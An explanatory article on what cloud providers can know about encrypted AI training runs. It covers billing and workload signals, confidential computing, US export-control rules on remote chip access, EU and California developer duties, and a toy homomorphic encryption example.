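# Encrypted AI training in the cloud and what providers can know about its purpose

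## What a cloud provider can see of a training run

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over the internet. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily because the largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and few firms can afford to build their own data centre. The cloud provider owns the buildings, chips and cables, so lawmakers have looked to it to spot training runs that might be dangerous or illegal. But the customer usually has good commercial reasons to keep its data and model private, and encryption lets it do so to a degree that depends on the technique. A provider may therefore host a training run for months without being able to tell what the resulting model is for.

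### What goes in and what comes out

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers (for a language model, usually the next word of a text), adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. Pre-training starts from random weights and uses a huge dataset, while fine-tuning adjusts the weights from an earlier run using a smaller dataset. Running a finished model, for instance to answer questions, is called inference. Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplication of large tables of numbers, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do very fast, so developers rent them by the thousand.

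The customer uploads the dataset and the code that defines the model and controls the training. For fine-tuning, it also uploads the starting weights. During the run, the code saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, so that a hardware fault does not erase weeks of work. After training, the customer downloads the final weights. It can run them on its own machines, move them to another cloud, sell them or publish them, and the first provider may never find out.

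A cloud provider runs the premises, power, network, servers and the management software that allots hardware to customers, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of cloud firms as intermediaries for AI regulation. The provider usually divides its servers into virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which runs beneath the customer's operating system and can access whatever is in a virtual machine's memory unless a special protection prevents it. A big customer may instead rent "bare metal", whole servers on which it installs all the software itself. The provider then has no program running beneath the customer's software, but it still controls the network and keeps the hardware in its building.

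### Five things a provider might know

A cloud provider learns who its customers are and how much computing they use through ordinary account management and billing. It collects names, addresses, bank or card details and the IP addresses from which people log in, and it records which chips each customer had and for how many hours. Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice*, in force since April 2026, classes personal information of this sort as "Service Data", separate from the "Customer Data" that customers hand over for processing. Google Cloud keeps most Service Data for up to 180 days and payment records typically for at least five years, so much of the detail about a run may be gone within six months while the payment records remain.

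Billing records are much better evidence than the customer's stated identity. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can fake a lot of the identity information but will find it very hard or impossible to alter the record of chips and hours. A genuine company name may also belong to a shell company, so a serious know-your-customer check, like those banks run, also covers who owns and controls the firm.

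The workload type is the broad kind of computation, such as training, inference or a climate simulation. It isn't listed on invoices, so a provider has to infer it from the hardware the customer ordered and from readings it already takes to keep the cluster healthy, such as power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, the layout of the network between GPUs, power and bandwidth among the records that providers already collect for commercial reasons. A single provider therefore has the raw data for this inference, but nobody routinely combines records from several providers.

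Cloud providers do not normally retain or inspect the content of a training run, meaning the dataset, code and weights, and they design their services to avoid doing so. Heim and colleagues found this from interviews and from the privacy policies of large and small firms. A provider would need direct access to the code or data to establish which dataset a customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test on its model, unless a new technique let the customer prove this without handing them over.

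Finally, the provider relies mainly on the customer to learn the purpose of a run, meaning what the trained model is intended to do and who will use it. Ansari includes a "stated purpose" in what a know-your-customer check for computing would cover. Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the provider collects a declaration of intended use and then tests it by running an automatic classifier over the technical readings. The provider could catch a customer who declares a weather simulation but trains a language model this way, but not one who declares a customer-service chatbot and trains a tool for writing phishing emails, because the chatbot and the phishing tool would both be trained with the same operations on the same chips.

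### From content to purpose

Encryption is only part of what keeps a provider from knowing the purpose of a training run, because reading the content would not fully reveal it.

A general language model's dataset is an enormous scrape of web pages, books and computer code, and another developer with quite different plans might have assembled much the same one. Its training code probably uses public software libraries. Its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a description of what the model does, so someone has to run and test it to find out. Even a thorough test only reveals abilities, which have many uses. A model that writes working software can write it for a hospital or for a criminal group. The customer may also not have decided how to use the model, may change its mind, or may sell the weights to a buyer who fine-tunes them for something else. These decisions happen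 after the run, when the provider may not be involved.

A provider that can see the training data can learn more about a model's purpose when the data is narrow. Drone footage with every armoured vehicle labelled leaves little doubt that the model has a military use, though it would not show whose military. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, created a separate reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the letters of genes and proteins. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might one day help to check such reports. The requirement used the type of data as a sign of risk and did not depend on the developer's intent. This was sensible because a model of protein sequences can serve both vaccine and weapons research.

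Encryption hides evidence about a training run's purpose from the provider. That evidence is sometimes strong but often weak. The loss is large when the customer is fine-tuning a model on a small, specialised dataset. But if the customer is pre-training a general model, a provider that read every file might still have to ask what the model is for.

### Stored, moving and in use

Data exists in three states, and a customer can encrypt it in one and leave it unencrypted in another. Data at rest sits on a disk. Data in transit travels over a network. Data in use is in a computer's memory or inside a chip while a program works on it. In *Confidential computing*, a briefing for the EU's data protection supervisor, Attoresi notes that security practice has traditionally concentrated on the first two states and left data at risk while it is being processed.

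Whether encryption at rest shuts out the provider depends on who holds the key. Google's platform for training models encrypts stored files by default with Google's own keys, which protects the customer against a thief with a stolen disk but not against Google. The customer can supply a key instead. According to Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*, that key covers the copy of the customer's code on the machines, the data the code loads and the temporary files it writes to disk. It does not cover the job's name, its region or a dataset's display name. For the job to run, the customer must also give a Google service account permission to encrypt and decrypt with the key. The customer's control lies in being able to withdraw that permission.

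Client-side encryption is stricter because the customer encrypts the files before they leave its premises, with keys the provider does not hold. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains in *Protecting data by using client-side encryption* that its storage service receives such files already encrypted and plays no role in encrypting or decrypting them. This keeps an archive almost completely private. But if the customer wants to train on the archive, the training program needs to read it, and that program runs on the provider's machines.

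Fireworks AI, a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, documents how its service encrypts their datasets and checkpoints. The customer creates a master key in a key-management service that the customer controls, and allows Fireworks to request encryption and decryption with that key. For each dataset or checkpoint, Fireworks generates a new 256-bit key, has the customer's service encrypt that key with the master key, and uses the new key to encrypt the file before writing it to storage. Fireworks keeps only the encrypted version of the new key. To read the file back, it must ask the customer's service to decrypt the key, and the customer's log records every request. If the customer revokes permission, new jobs fail at once and running jobs fail after about five minutes. While a job runs, however, Fireworks' machines hold the data unencrypted in memory, which the company says "is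 inherent to training a model on it". The customer's key does not protect job names or hyperparameters, the settings that govern training.

Ordinary training inherently exposes data while it is being processed. Each step multiplies the model's weights by numbers that represent the data. Standard encryption scrambles those numbers so that no useful relation between them survives, and multiplying the scrambled versions would produce noise. The machine therefore has to decrypt the data first, and anyone with sufficient control over the machine can then, in principle, copy it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, describes this exposure as the gap left by the usual encryption of data in storage and in transit.

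Two methods are meant to keep a cloud provider from reading the data in a training run. Cryptographic computation, using homomorphic encryption or secure multi-party computation, changes the mathematics so that machines can calculate on data they cannot read. Isolated hardware, sold as confidential computing, leaves the calculations unchanged but has the processor seal off an area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter.

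The second is already a commercial product, and several recent works treat it as one. Among them, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, says that the main demand is for inference, where a firm wants to serve a model from somebody else's data centre, and that an organisation can also use the same hardware for training.

### The example: 1,024 GPUs for 90 days

The table illustrates the differences with a hypothetical customer that rents 1,024 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, a widely used training chip, for 90 days. The figures are based on NVIDIA's published specifications for the SXM version of the chip.

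| Quantity | Value | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 128 | 8 GPUs in each |
| Chip-hours | 2,211,840 | 1,024 GPUs × 2,160 hours |
| GPU memory | about 82 terabytes | 80 gigabytes per GPU |
| Maximum power of the GPUs | about 717 kilowatts | 700 watts per GPU |
| Peak speed | about 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP per second | about 989 trillion per GPU |
| Upper limit for the whole run | about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | peak speed for all 90 days |
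| Plausible total | about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 34% of the upper limit |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOPs a second for the H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the multiplication. Without sparsity, the figure is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its cluster. No real run keeps every chip at full speed, and Heim and colleagues assume 34% of full speed in a worked example.

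By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). The plausible total would therefore be enough to train a language model of 70 billion weights on some 6.4 trillion tokens. That is a serious model, but the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which would make them at least 37 times bigger.

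Suppose first that the customer encrypts nothing itself. The provider knows the name on the account and that the customer is using 128 servers for 90 days. It could probably tell that the customer is training a model from the servers' power draw and the traffic between them. It could also technically open the dataset, read the code, and copy a checkpoint and run it to see what the model can do. Contract, law and its own policy restrain it from doing so.

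If the customer encrypts its stored files and keeps the keys, the provider cannot read the disks. But for 90 days the data, the code and the model being trained are unencrypted in the memory of the 128 servers, where a provider that controls the hypervisor could read them. This would be harder on bare metal. If an investigator arrives on day 45, a willing or compelled provider could still look at the run. By day 91 the memory is clear, and the provider can offer only encrypted files and its billing records. With keys like those at Google or Fireworks, however, the provider's service can keep decrypting the stored files until the customer withdraws permission.

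In the third arrangement, the customer also protects data in use. This does not require switching chips, since NVIDIA states that its H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing built in. Before any key reaches the machines, the hardware must produce an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software are running. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, an outside attestation service checks this statement, and a second service, the key broker, releases the keys into the sealed area only if the check passes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on the newer Blackwell generation, the protection covers the main processor, the GPU memory and the links between them, including those from one GPU to another.

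If all of this works as designed, the provider can no longer read the content on any of the 90 days. It still knows who pays and for how many chips. It can also measure the power each server draws and the volume and timing of traffic between servers. Heim and colleagues count these among the readings that need no privileged software on the machine, and they may well be enough to recognise training. The provider has the customer's declaration of the run's purpose, if it asked for one, but no file to check it against.

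## What the legal texts ask providers to know and report

A provider whose customer encrypts a whole training run still knows who is paying and how many chips it has rented out. US law now relies mostly on those two facts. Since 19 November 2026, a company that ships advanced US chips to an overseas data centre, or runs one, has needed a licence if the data centre provides a large amount of computing power to customers headquartered in China or certain other countries, almost regardless of what those customers compute.

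Purpose matters in two places: an exception to that rule for systems that recommend products or posts, and a 2025 policy on models for weapons and military intelligence. In both cases, a provider that cannot see the content may have little evidence of purpose besides the customer's word. Earlier proposals would have required providers to report large training runs or ask customers for their business purpose, but none took effect.

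### Renting a chip was not exporting it

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that are exported from the United States, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. A transfer includes a change in who uses an item or what it is used for. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports, re-exports and transfers need a licence. A customer who rents a computer over the internet never takes possession of it, so it is not obvious that the rental is any of these.

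In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also concluded that hosting software on a US server was not an export if foreign users could run the program but not download it, and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Sanctions lists still applied, but under the ordinary licence rules a provider had no reason to ask where a customer had its headquarters, how many chips it was using or what it was training.

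This mattered much more after October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to certain destinations to keep them from foreign military and intelligence services. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to buyers anywhere with headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives this history and cites public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy the chips, but on Wiley's reading of the 2009 and 2014 opinions, it could rent the same chips from a data centre there without one.

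### Three attempts that failed

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 relied instead on emergency powers against cyber-attacks. It required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making US cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

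A provider can hardly test a model for hacking ability before the customer has trained it, so the order used size as a stand-in until the department set its own technical conditions. A model counted if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in one data centre with very fast networking and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The example customer from the previous section, with 1,024 H100s for 90 days, falls far below both thresholds. Its plausible total is about a thirty-seventh of the operations threshold, and its peak speed is about a hundredth of the speed threshold, or a fiftieth in the chip's faster 8-bit format.

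The department published its proposal in January 2024. Providers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report a covered training run within 15 days of the run or of having "knowledge" of it. The report would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, which a provider already has on file. It would also have included the estimated number of operations, which the provider can work out from its own chip records. The provider would have had to ask the customer for the remaining items, which were the expected start and end dates and the customer's cybersecurity practices.

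The proposal's central definition was awkward. A covered model had to meet technical conditions, which the department would publish and update, and also have capabilities that could aid attacks, such as finding software vulnerabilities or writing deceptive messages. Read literally, the second requirement depends on content, which encryption can hide from the provider. In practice, providers would probably have relied on the technical conditions on size. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the order that called for the duty to report training runs, but the identity checks rested on a separate order Trump had signed in January 2021.

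California's SB 1047 came closest to making providers ask about purpose. The bill mostly concerned developers, but one section would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and "business purpose", and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to log the customer's IP addresses and access times, keep its records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's machines down promptly. A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, with a lower threshold for fine-tuning.

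The operator would therefore have recorded a purpose, but the bill gave it no way to check whether that purpose was accurate. A customer could truthfully have written "general-purpose language model". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system would be used in high-risk settings. A cloud provider, however, is poorly placed to supply information about that use.

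The bureau tried a much broader approach in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, to any user in any country, subject to exceptions. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

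### Training for weapons or military intelligence

On 13 May 2025 the bureau put out a short document that does turn on purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence under existing "catch-all" controls, which cover otherwise permitted dealings when they serve a forbidden end:

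- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for a party with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country;
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, so that they will train models for such a party;
- support or services by a US person that may assist such training.

The third needs no movement of chips, so it can reach an American engineer who helps a foreign customer set up a run.

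In each case the licence requirement arises only if someone has "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The provider must know where the customer is headquartered, what type of workload it is running and what the finished model is for. The model's purpose is the hardest of these to learn. The policy does not depend on the amount of computing, so a small run does not exempt a provider that knows of a forbidden purpose.

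The statement does not require companies to collect a declaration of purpose from every customer or to file periodic reports. The bureau does point them to lists of warning signs and recommended checks, and it forbids them to "self-blind" to avoid the licence requirement. A provider in the example that never learns what a sealed model is for may therefore never trigger the requirement, unless it should have known from the customer's name, history or behaviour.

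The bureau defines training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while optimisation algorithms assess and improve its output. This clearly describes pre-training, but it is less clear how the definition applies to fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled images, where the data reveals the most about a military use.

The bureau may also put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts the company's access to US goods and technology, without proving a violation. It is enough that the company trains models that could support such uses for D:5 parties. That test is easier to meet than one based on what the provider knew.

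### Chips sold to China, and who may log in to them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of license applications to export chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200 to China. Previously, the bureau presumed it would refuse these applications. To qualify, the exporter must certify, among other things, that US customers will not face delays, that a US laboratory will test the chips, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States.

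Some of the conditions deal with remote users. The company receiving the chips must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The application must list any remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The receiving facility must manage and limit the computing it rents out for both training and inference.

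The exporter is legally required to certify, while the data centre in China does the daily screening. Both have to know who the users are. Since training and inference count alike, the data centre does not need to tell them apart or open anyone's files for this purpose. The weakness is that the bureau sees a list of remote users when the exporter applies, and afterwards depends on checks by a company outside its territory.

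### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The current rule closes much of the gap between buying and renting. The bureau filed it on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which took effect before public comment, and it has been in force since its publication on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence" and does not refer to a more advanced kind of system. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

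The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, still applies to the chips. A party needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer them if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to an entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) includes "direct or indirect" access, so a data centre's use of a reseller to serve a Chinese customer does not remove the requirement. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

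The duty first falls on whoever ships the chips, which may be a manufacturer or a server dealer, but it can later pass to the provider. If a data centre receives its chips lawfully and then begins to serve such customers on a significant scale, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must obtain a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of US content does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement.

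A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to be outside this rule, even though the phrase "data centers, wherever located" suggests that American data centres count too. A sale from one US company to another for use in the United States is neither an export nor a re-export, and a "transfer (in-country)" in these regulations takes place within a foreign country. The bureau also refers to overseas data centres when it describes the new restrictions. The 2025 policy on weapons and military intelligence could still apply to people who help the Chinese company.

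#### From chips to TPP

The line between significant and insignificant is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance, or TPP, is the measure the bureau uses to decide which chips to control, and the definition is in a technical note to entry 3A090 of its control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and the formula counts it as two operations because manufacturers' data sheets do. The bit length is the size of the numbers. If a chip supports several formats, the formula uses the one that gives the highest result. It excludes speeds that depend on sparsity.

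An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

The chip's TPP is practically the same in its 8-bit format, because it works about twice as fast on numbers half as long. The example customer's 1,024 chips, at 15,824 TPP each, total about 16.2 million TPP, which is 35% above the threshold.

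| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,824 | 759 |
| Fastest chip eligible for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule | just under 21,000 | 572 |
| NVIDIA B200 | about 36,000 | 334 |

A customer crosses the new threshold with 95 ordinary eight-chip H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. A customer would have needed about 38,000 H100s to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order within 90 days, at the 34% utilisation assumed earlier. The new threshold takes about a fiftieth as many H100s to reach, but it applies to a much narrower set of customers.

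TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental does not affect it. A customer with 700 H100s for two years would do over five times as much arithmetic as the example customer does in 90 days and still be under the threshold. This fits poorly with the bureau's stated aim of hindering the training of advanced models, because the size of a training run depends on both speed and time. But it makes the rule much easier to apply, because the provider can look up the TPP of each chip model and multiply it by the number of chips allotted, and the customer's encryption does not affect the result.

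The bureau is less clear about whose chips to add together. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 512 H100s in the same building, neither reaches the threshold of 12 million TPP, but together they have 16.2 million. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as covering what a data centre provides to companies of this kind, in the plural, so a cautious provider would count both customers' chips together.

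The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that run as one system over a network, pooling their hardware, sharing jobs and keeping copies of the same data. If the example customer used 512 chips at each of two such sites, each site would provide about 8.1 million TPP, and the combined figure would count. A provider knows how it has connected its own sites, so encryption doesn't hide this either. The firm advises companies with several sites to work out whether the definition covers them and whether to separate the computing that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

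#### Where the customer has its headquarters

The headquarters test covers parent companies, so a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen counts as Chinese for this purpose, wherever its engineers work. Providers must check more than headquarters. The bureau expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. A minority Chinese shareholder would not by itself change where a company counts as headquartered, but the provider should know about it and may find through it a parent company that the customer did not mention.

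Whether a provider needs a licence can also change during a rental. Suppose a German firm is renting the 1,024 chips in Malaysia, and a Chinese group buys the firm on day 45. The data, the code and the number of chips stay the same, but the provider is now giving 16.2 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. Once the provider has "knowledge" of this, the change-of-use provision appears to require a licence. A check done only when the customer opens its account would miss the sale.

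The rule thus combines the provider's own chip count, which is some of its best evidence, with the customer's account of its ownership, which is some of its weaker evidence. Encrypting the training run affects neither.

The basic test also does not depend on the type of workload. A Chinese weather institute running a climate simulation on 1,024 H100s is in the same position as a Chinese AI company training a language model. The bureau says it is concerned about the training and running of advanced AI models, but it based the licence requirement on access to computing power. The provider therefore does not have to prove that a customer is training anything, but the requirement also covers some customers who are not.

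#### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold before 19 November 2026 have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to apply for a licence to continue. A data centre that carries on without a licence after that may "face future export restrictions", so its incentive to comply is the risk of losing access to new chips.

This gives the provider a deadline to learn something about customers it may have accepted years ago, when the 2009 and 2014 opinions were the accepted guide. Lawyers disagree with the government about that period. Wiley says that, before the new rule, export controls did not stop data centres from offering remote access to places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau now makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status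 of those earlier arrangements. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position considerably without abolishing it entirely. For instance, a Chinese customer with 500 H100s remains below the threshold if its provider has no other such customers.

#### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which predict which product, video or post a person is likely to choose and rank the options. The bureau cites systems used by online retailers and social media companies as examples, and explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". Large Chinese shopping and video companies need a great deal of computing for these systems, so the exception could cover a lot of business.

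It is also the point at which the provider has to know what the computing is for. Suppose the example customer is headquartered in Shanghai and tells the provider that its 1,024 chips are training a recommender for a shopping app. No licence is necessary if this is true, but one is if the customer is training a general language model. The customer's identity and the 16.2 million TPP are the same in both cases.

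Without encryption, a provider with permission to look at the data could probably tell quickly what kind of model a customer is training. A dataset of clicks, purchases and product numbers is strong evidence of a recommender, while a scrape of the web is evidence of something else. If the customer encrypts data in use as well as in storage, the provider must rely on the customer's declaration, what it knows about the customer's business, and what it can observe of the workload from outside. Knowing that the customer is a large online retailer helps but isn't conclusive, because such retailers train language models too.

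Whether a system counts as "commercial" depends on who uses it. Software that ranks videos for an advertising-funded app is plainly commercial, but the same software ranking reports for a security ministry presumably is not. A provider that confirmed from the code that it was hosting a recommender would therefore still need to know whom the recommender served.

The exception is for a type of system, but a retailer may train a recommender and a chatbot on the same cluster on the same day. A provider that relied on the exception when the contract began would need some reason to think that it still applied months later. The deadline for existing customers raises the same issue. The bureau introduces the exception with "However", immediately after the 90-day requirement, which suggests that a data centre already hosting only recommenders need not apply. But such a data centre has to be fairly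 sure what its customers are doing before it lets the February deadline pass without applying.

#### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the data centre will have no Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are due monthly, and Morrison Foerster say the party that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them.

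The exemption does not cover the control on remote access. An American provider in Malaysia can receive its chips without the destination licence, but if it then rents 1,024 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent, it exceeds the threshold just as any other provider would.

The Remote Access Security Act would address the problem more directly by adding remote access to the export-control statute, so the bureau could regulate renting a chip as well as moving it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The November rule does not depend on the bill, which explains why it so carefully ties a cloud service to an export, re-export or transfer of hardware.

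### The rules side by side

None of these texts requires a provider to inspect the data, code or weights, so the table leaves out content.

| Text | Status | Identity | Quantity | Workload type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Revoked January 2025 | Foreign customer | Over 10^26 operations, on a very large cluster | Training | No; size stood in for hacking ability |
| January 2024 proposal | Not final when the order behind its reporting duty fell | Foreign customer and owners | Size conditions to be published | Training | No, but the model's potential for attacks |
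| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Any customer above the line | Enough to train a covered model | Whether the customer intends to train one | Business purpose, as stated |
| May 2025 statement | Current | Headquarters in Macau or D:5 | No threshold | Training | Weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |
| January 2026 rule | Current | Remote users | No threshold for remote users | Training and inference alike | Not part of the customer checks |
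| November 2026 rule | Current | Headquarters, including the ultimate parent's | Over 12,000,000 TPP | Any | Only for the recommender exception |

The failed proposals would have required providers to file reports, whereas the current rules mostly require them to get permission. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have received a notice of each covered run and could have assessed it later. Under the November rule, the government hears from a provider only when it applies for a licence, which it does only if it has concluded that serving the customer requires one. A provider that wrongly accepts a claim to the recommender exception sends nothing, so the bureau has no report that could reveal the mistake.

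### Duties on developers

Other laws require the company that trains the model to provide the information. It has the data, code and weights and knows what it plans to do with them, so it can answer even when encryption hides them from the cloud provider.

The EU's AI Act is the broadest example. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model, not a cloud provider. The developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the type and origin of the training data, and the computing used. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level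 or learning that it will.

Suppose the example customer trains a language model and offers it in the EU. The plausible training total of about 2.7 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold for systemic risk. Running at full speed for all 90 days would still keep the total below the threshold in the 16-bit format, but the theoretical peak in the faster 8-bit format would bring it to about 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The plausible total is well above the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a guide to which models are general-purpose, so the customer would normally have to document the model's data and intended tasks. The Act does not require the cloud provider to report the run.

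California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, also imposes no requirements on cloud operators. It omits the section of SB 1047 that would have required cluster operators to ask customers for a business purpose. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing a new model of that size, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

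These laws get information from the party best placed to give it, and they work equally well whether the developer trains on its own machines or rented ones. But they depend on the developer to come forward. If a developer conceals a run or understates its size, the cloud provider's billing records may be the best independent evidence of the run, but neither law requires the provider to disclose them unprompted.

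## Training on data that stays encrypted: the theory

Cryptography allows a cloud provider to do all the arithmetic of a training run without being able to read the numbers. Two techniques for this have mathematical proofs of security. Homomorphic encryption lets a single provider calculate on encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation splits every number between several servers so that no single server can read it. The proofs cover the values in the data and the model but not the program, so the provider still sees roughly what kind of model it is training and how big it is.

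### Calculating on encrypted numbers

A homomorphic encryption scheme has four procedures:

- Key generation: the customer creates a secret key for decrypting, usually a public key for encrypting, and an evaluation key that the provider needs for its calculations.
- Encryption: the customer turns each number into a ciphertext, its encrypted form.
- Evaluation: the provider takes the evaluation key, the ciphertexts and a program, and produces a new ciphertext. The program is a "circuit", a fixed sequence of operations such as additions and multiplications.
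- Decryption: the customer uses the secret key to read the result.

The scheme is correct if, for a program C and numbers m₁ to mₖ,

Dec(Eval(C, Enc(m₁), …, Enc(mₖ))) = C(m₁, …, mₖ)

When the customer decrypts the result, they get exactly what the program would have produced from the unencrypted numbers. The definition in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) requires this, with a negligible chance of failure, for every program up to some limit on depth, which is the number of operations that must run one after another.

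A scheme could be correct but useless if the provider simply attached the program to the ciphertext and left the customer to run it after decrypting. *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (Albrecht, Chase and colleagues, 2018) therefore also requires that neither ciphertext size nor decryption time increase with the complexity of the program.

A toy scheme of the kind in *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the customer takes a random multiple of 101 and adds a small even number and the bit. To decrypt, the customer divides the result by 101. The remainder is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0.

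Three encryptions of 1 might be 714 (7 × 101 + 7), 409 (4 × 101 + 5) and 912 (9 × 101 + 3). The provider multiplies the first two and gets 292,026. When the customer divides that by 101, the remainder is 35, an odd number, and 1 × 1 is indeed 1. The provider has multiplied two bits without knowing either of them. (Anyone could find a key of 101 by trial and error, so a secure version needs enormous numbers.)

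### Noise and bootstrapping

The remainders 7, 5 and 3 are called noise. Without them, the ciphertexts would be exact multiples of the key, which would reveal it, but noise grows during a calculation. Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. If the provider then multiplies 292,026 by 912, the noise reaches 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. This is more than the key, 101, so the remainder becomes 4 and the customer gets 0 instead of 1. *On the use of homomorphic encryption to secure cloud computing* (2015) puts the safe limit for noise at half the key.

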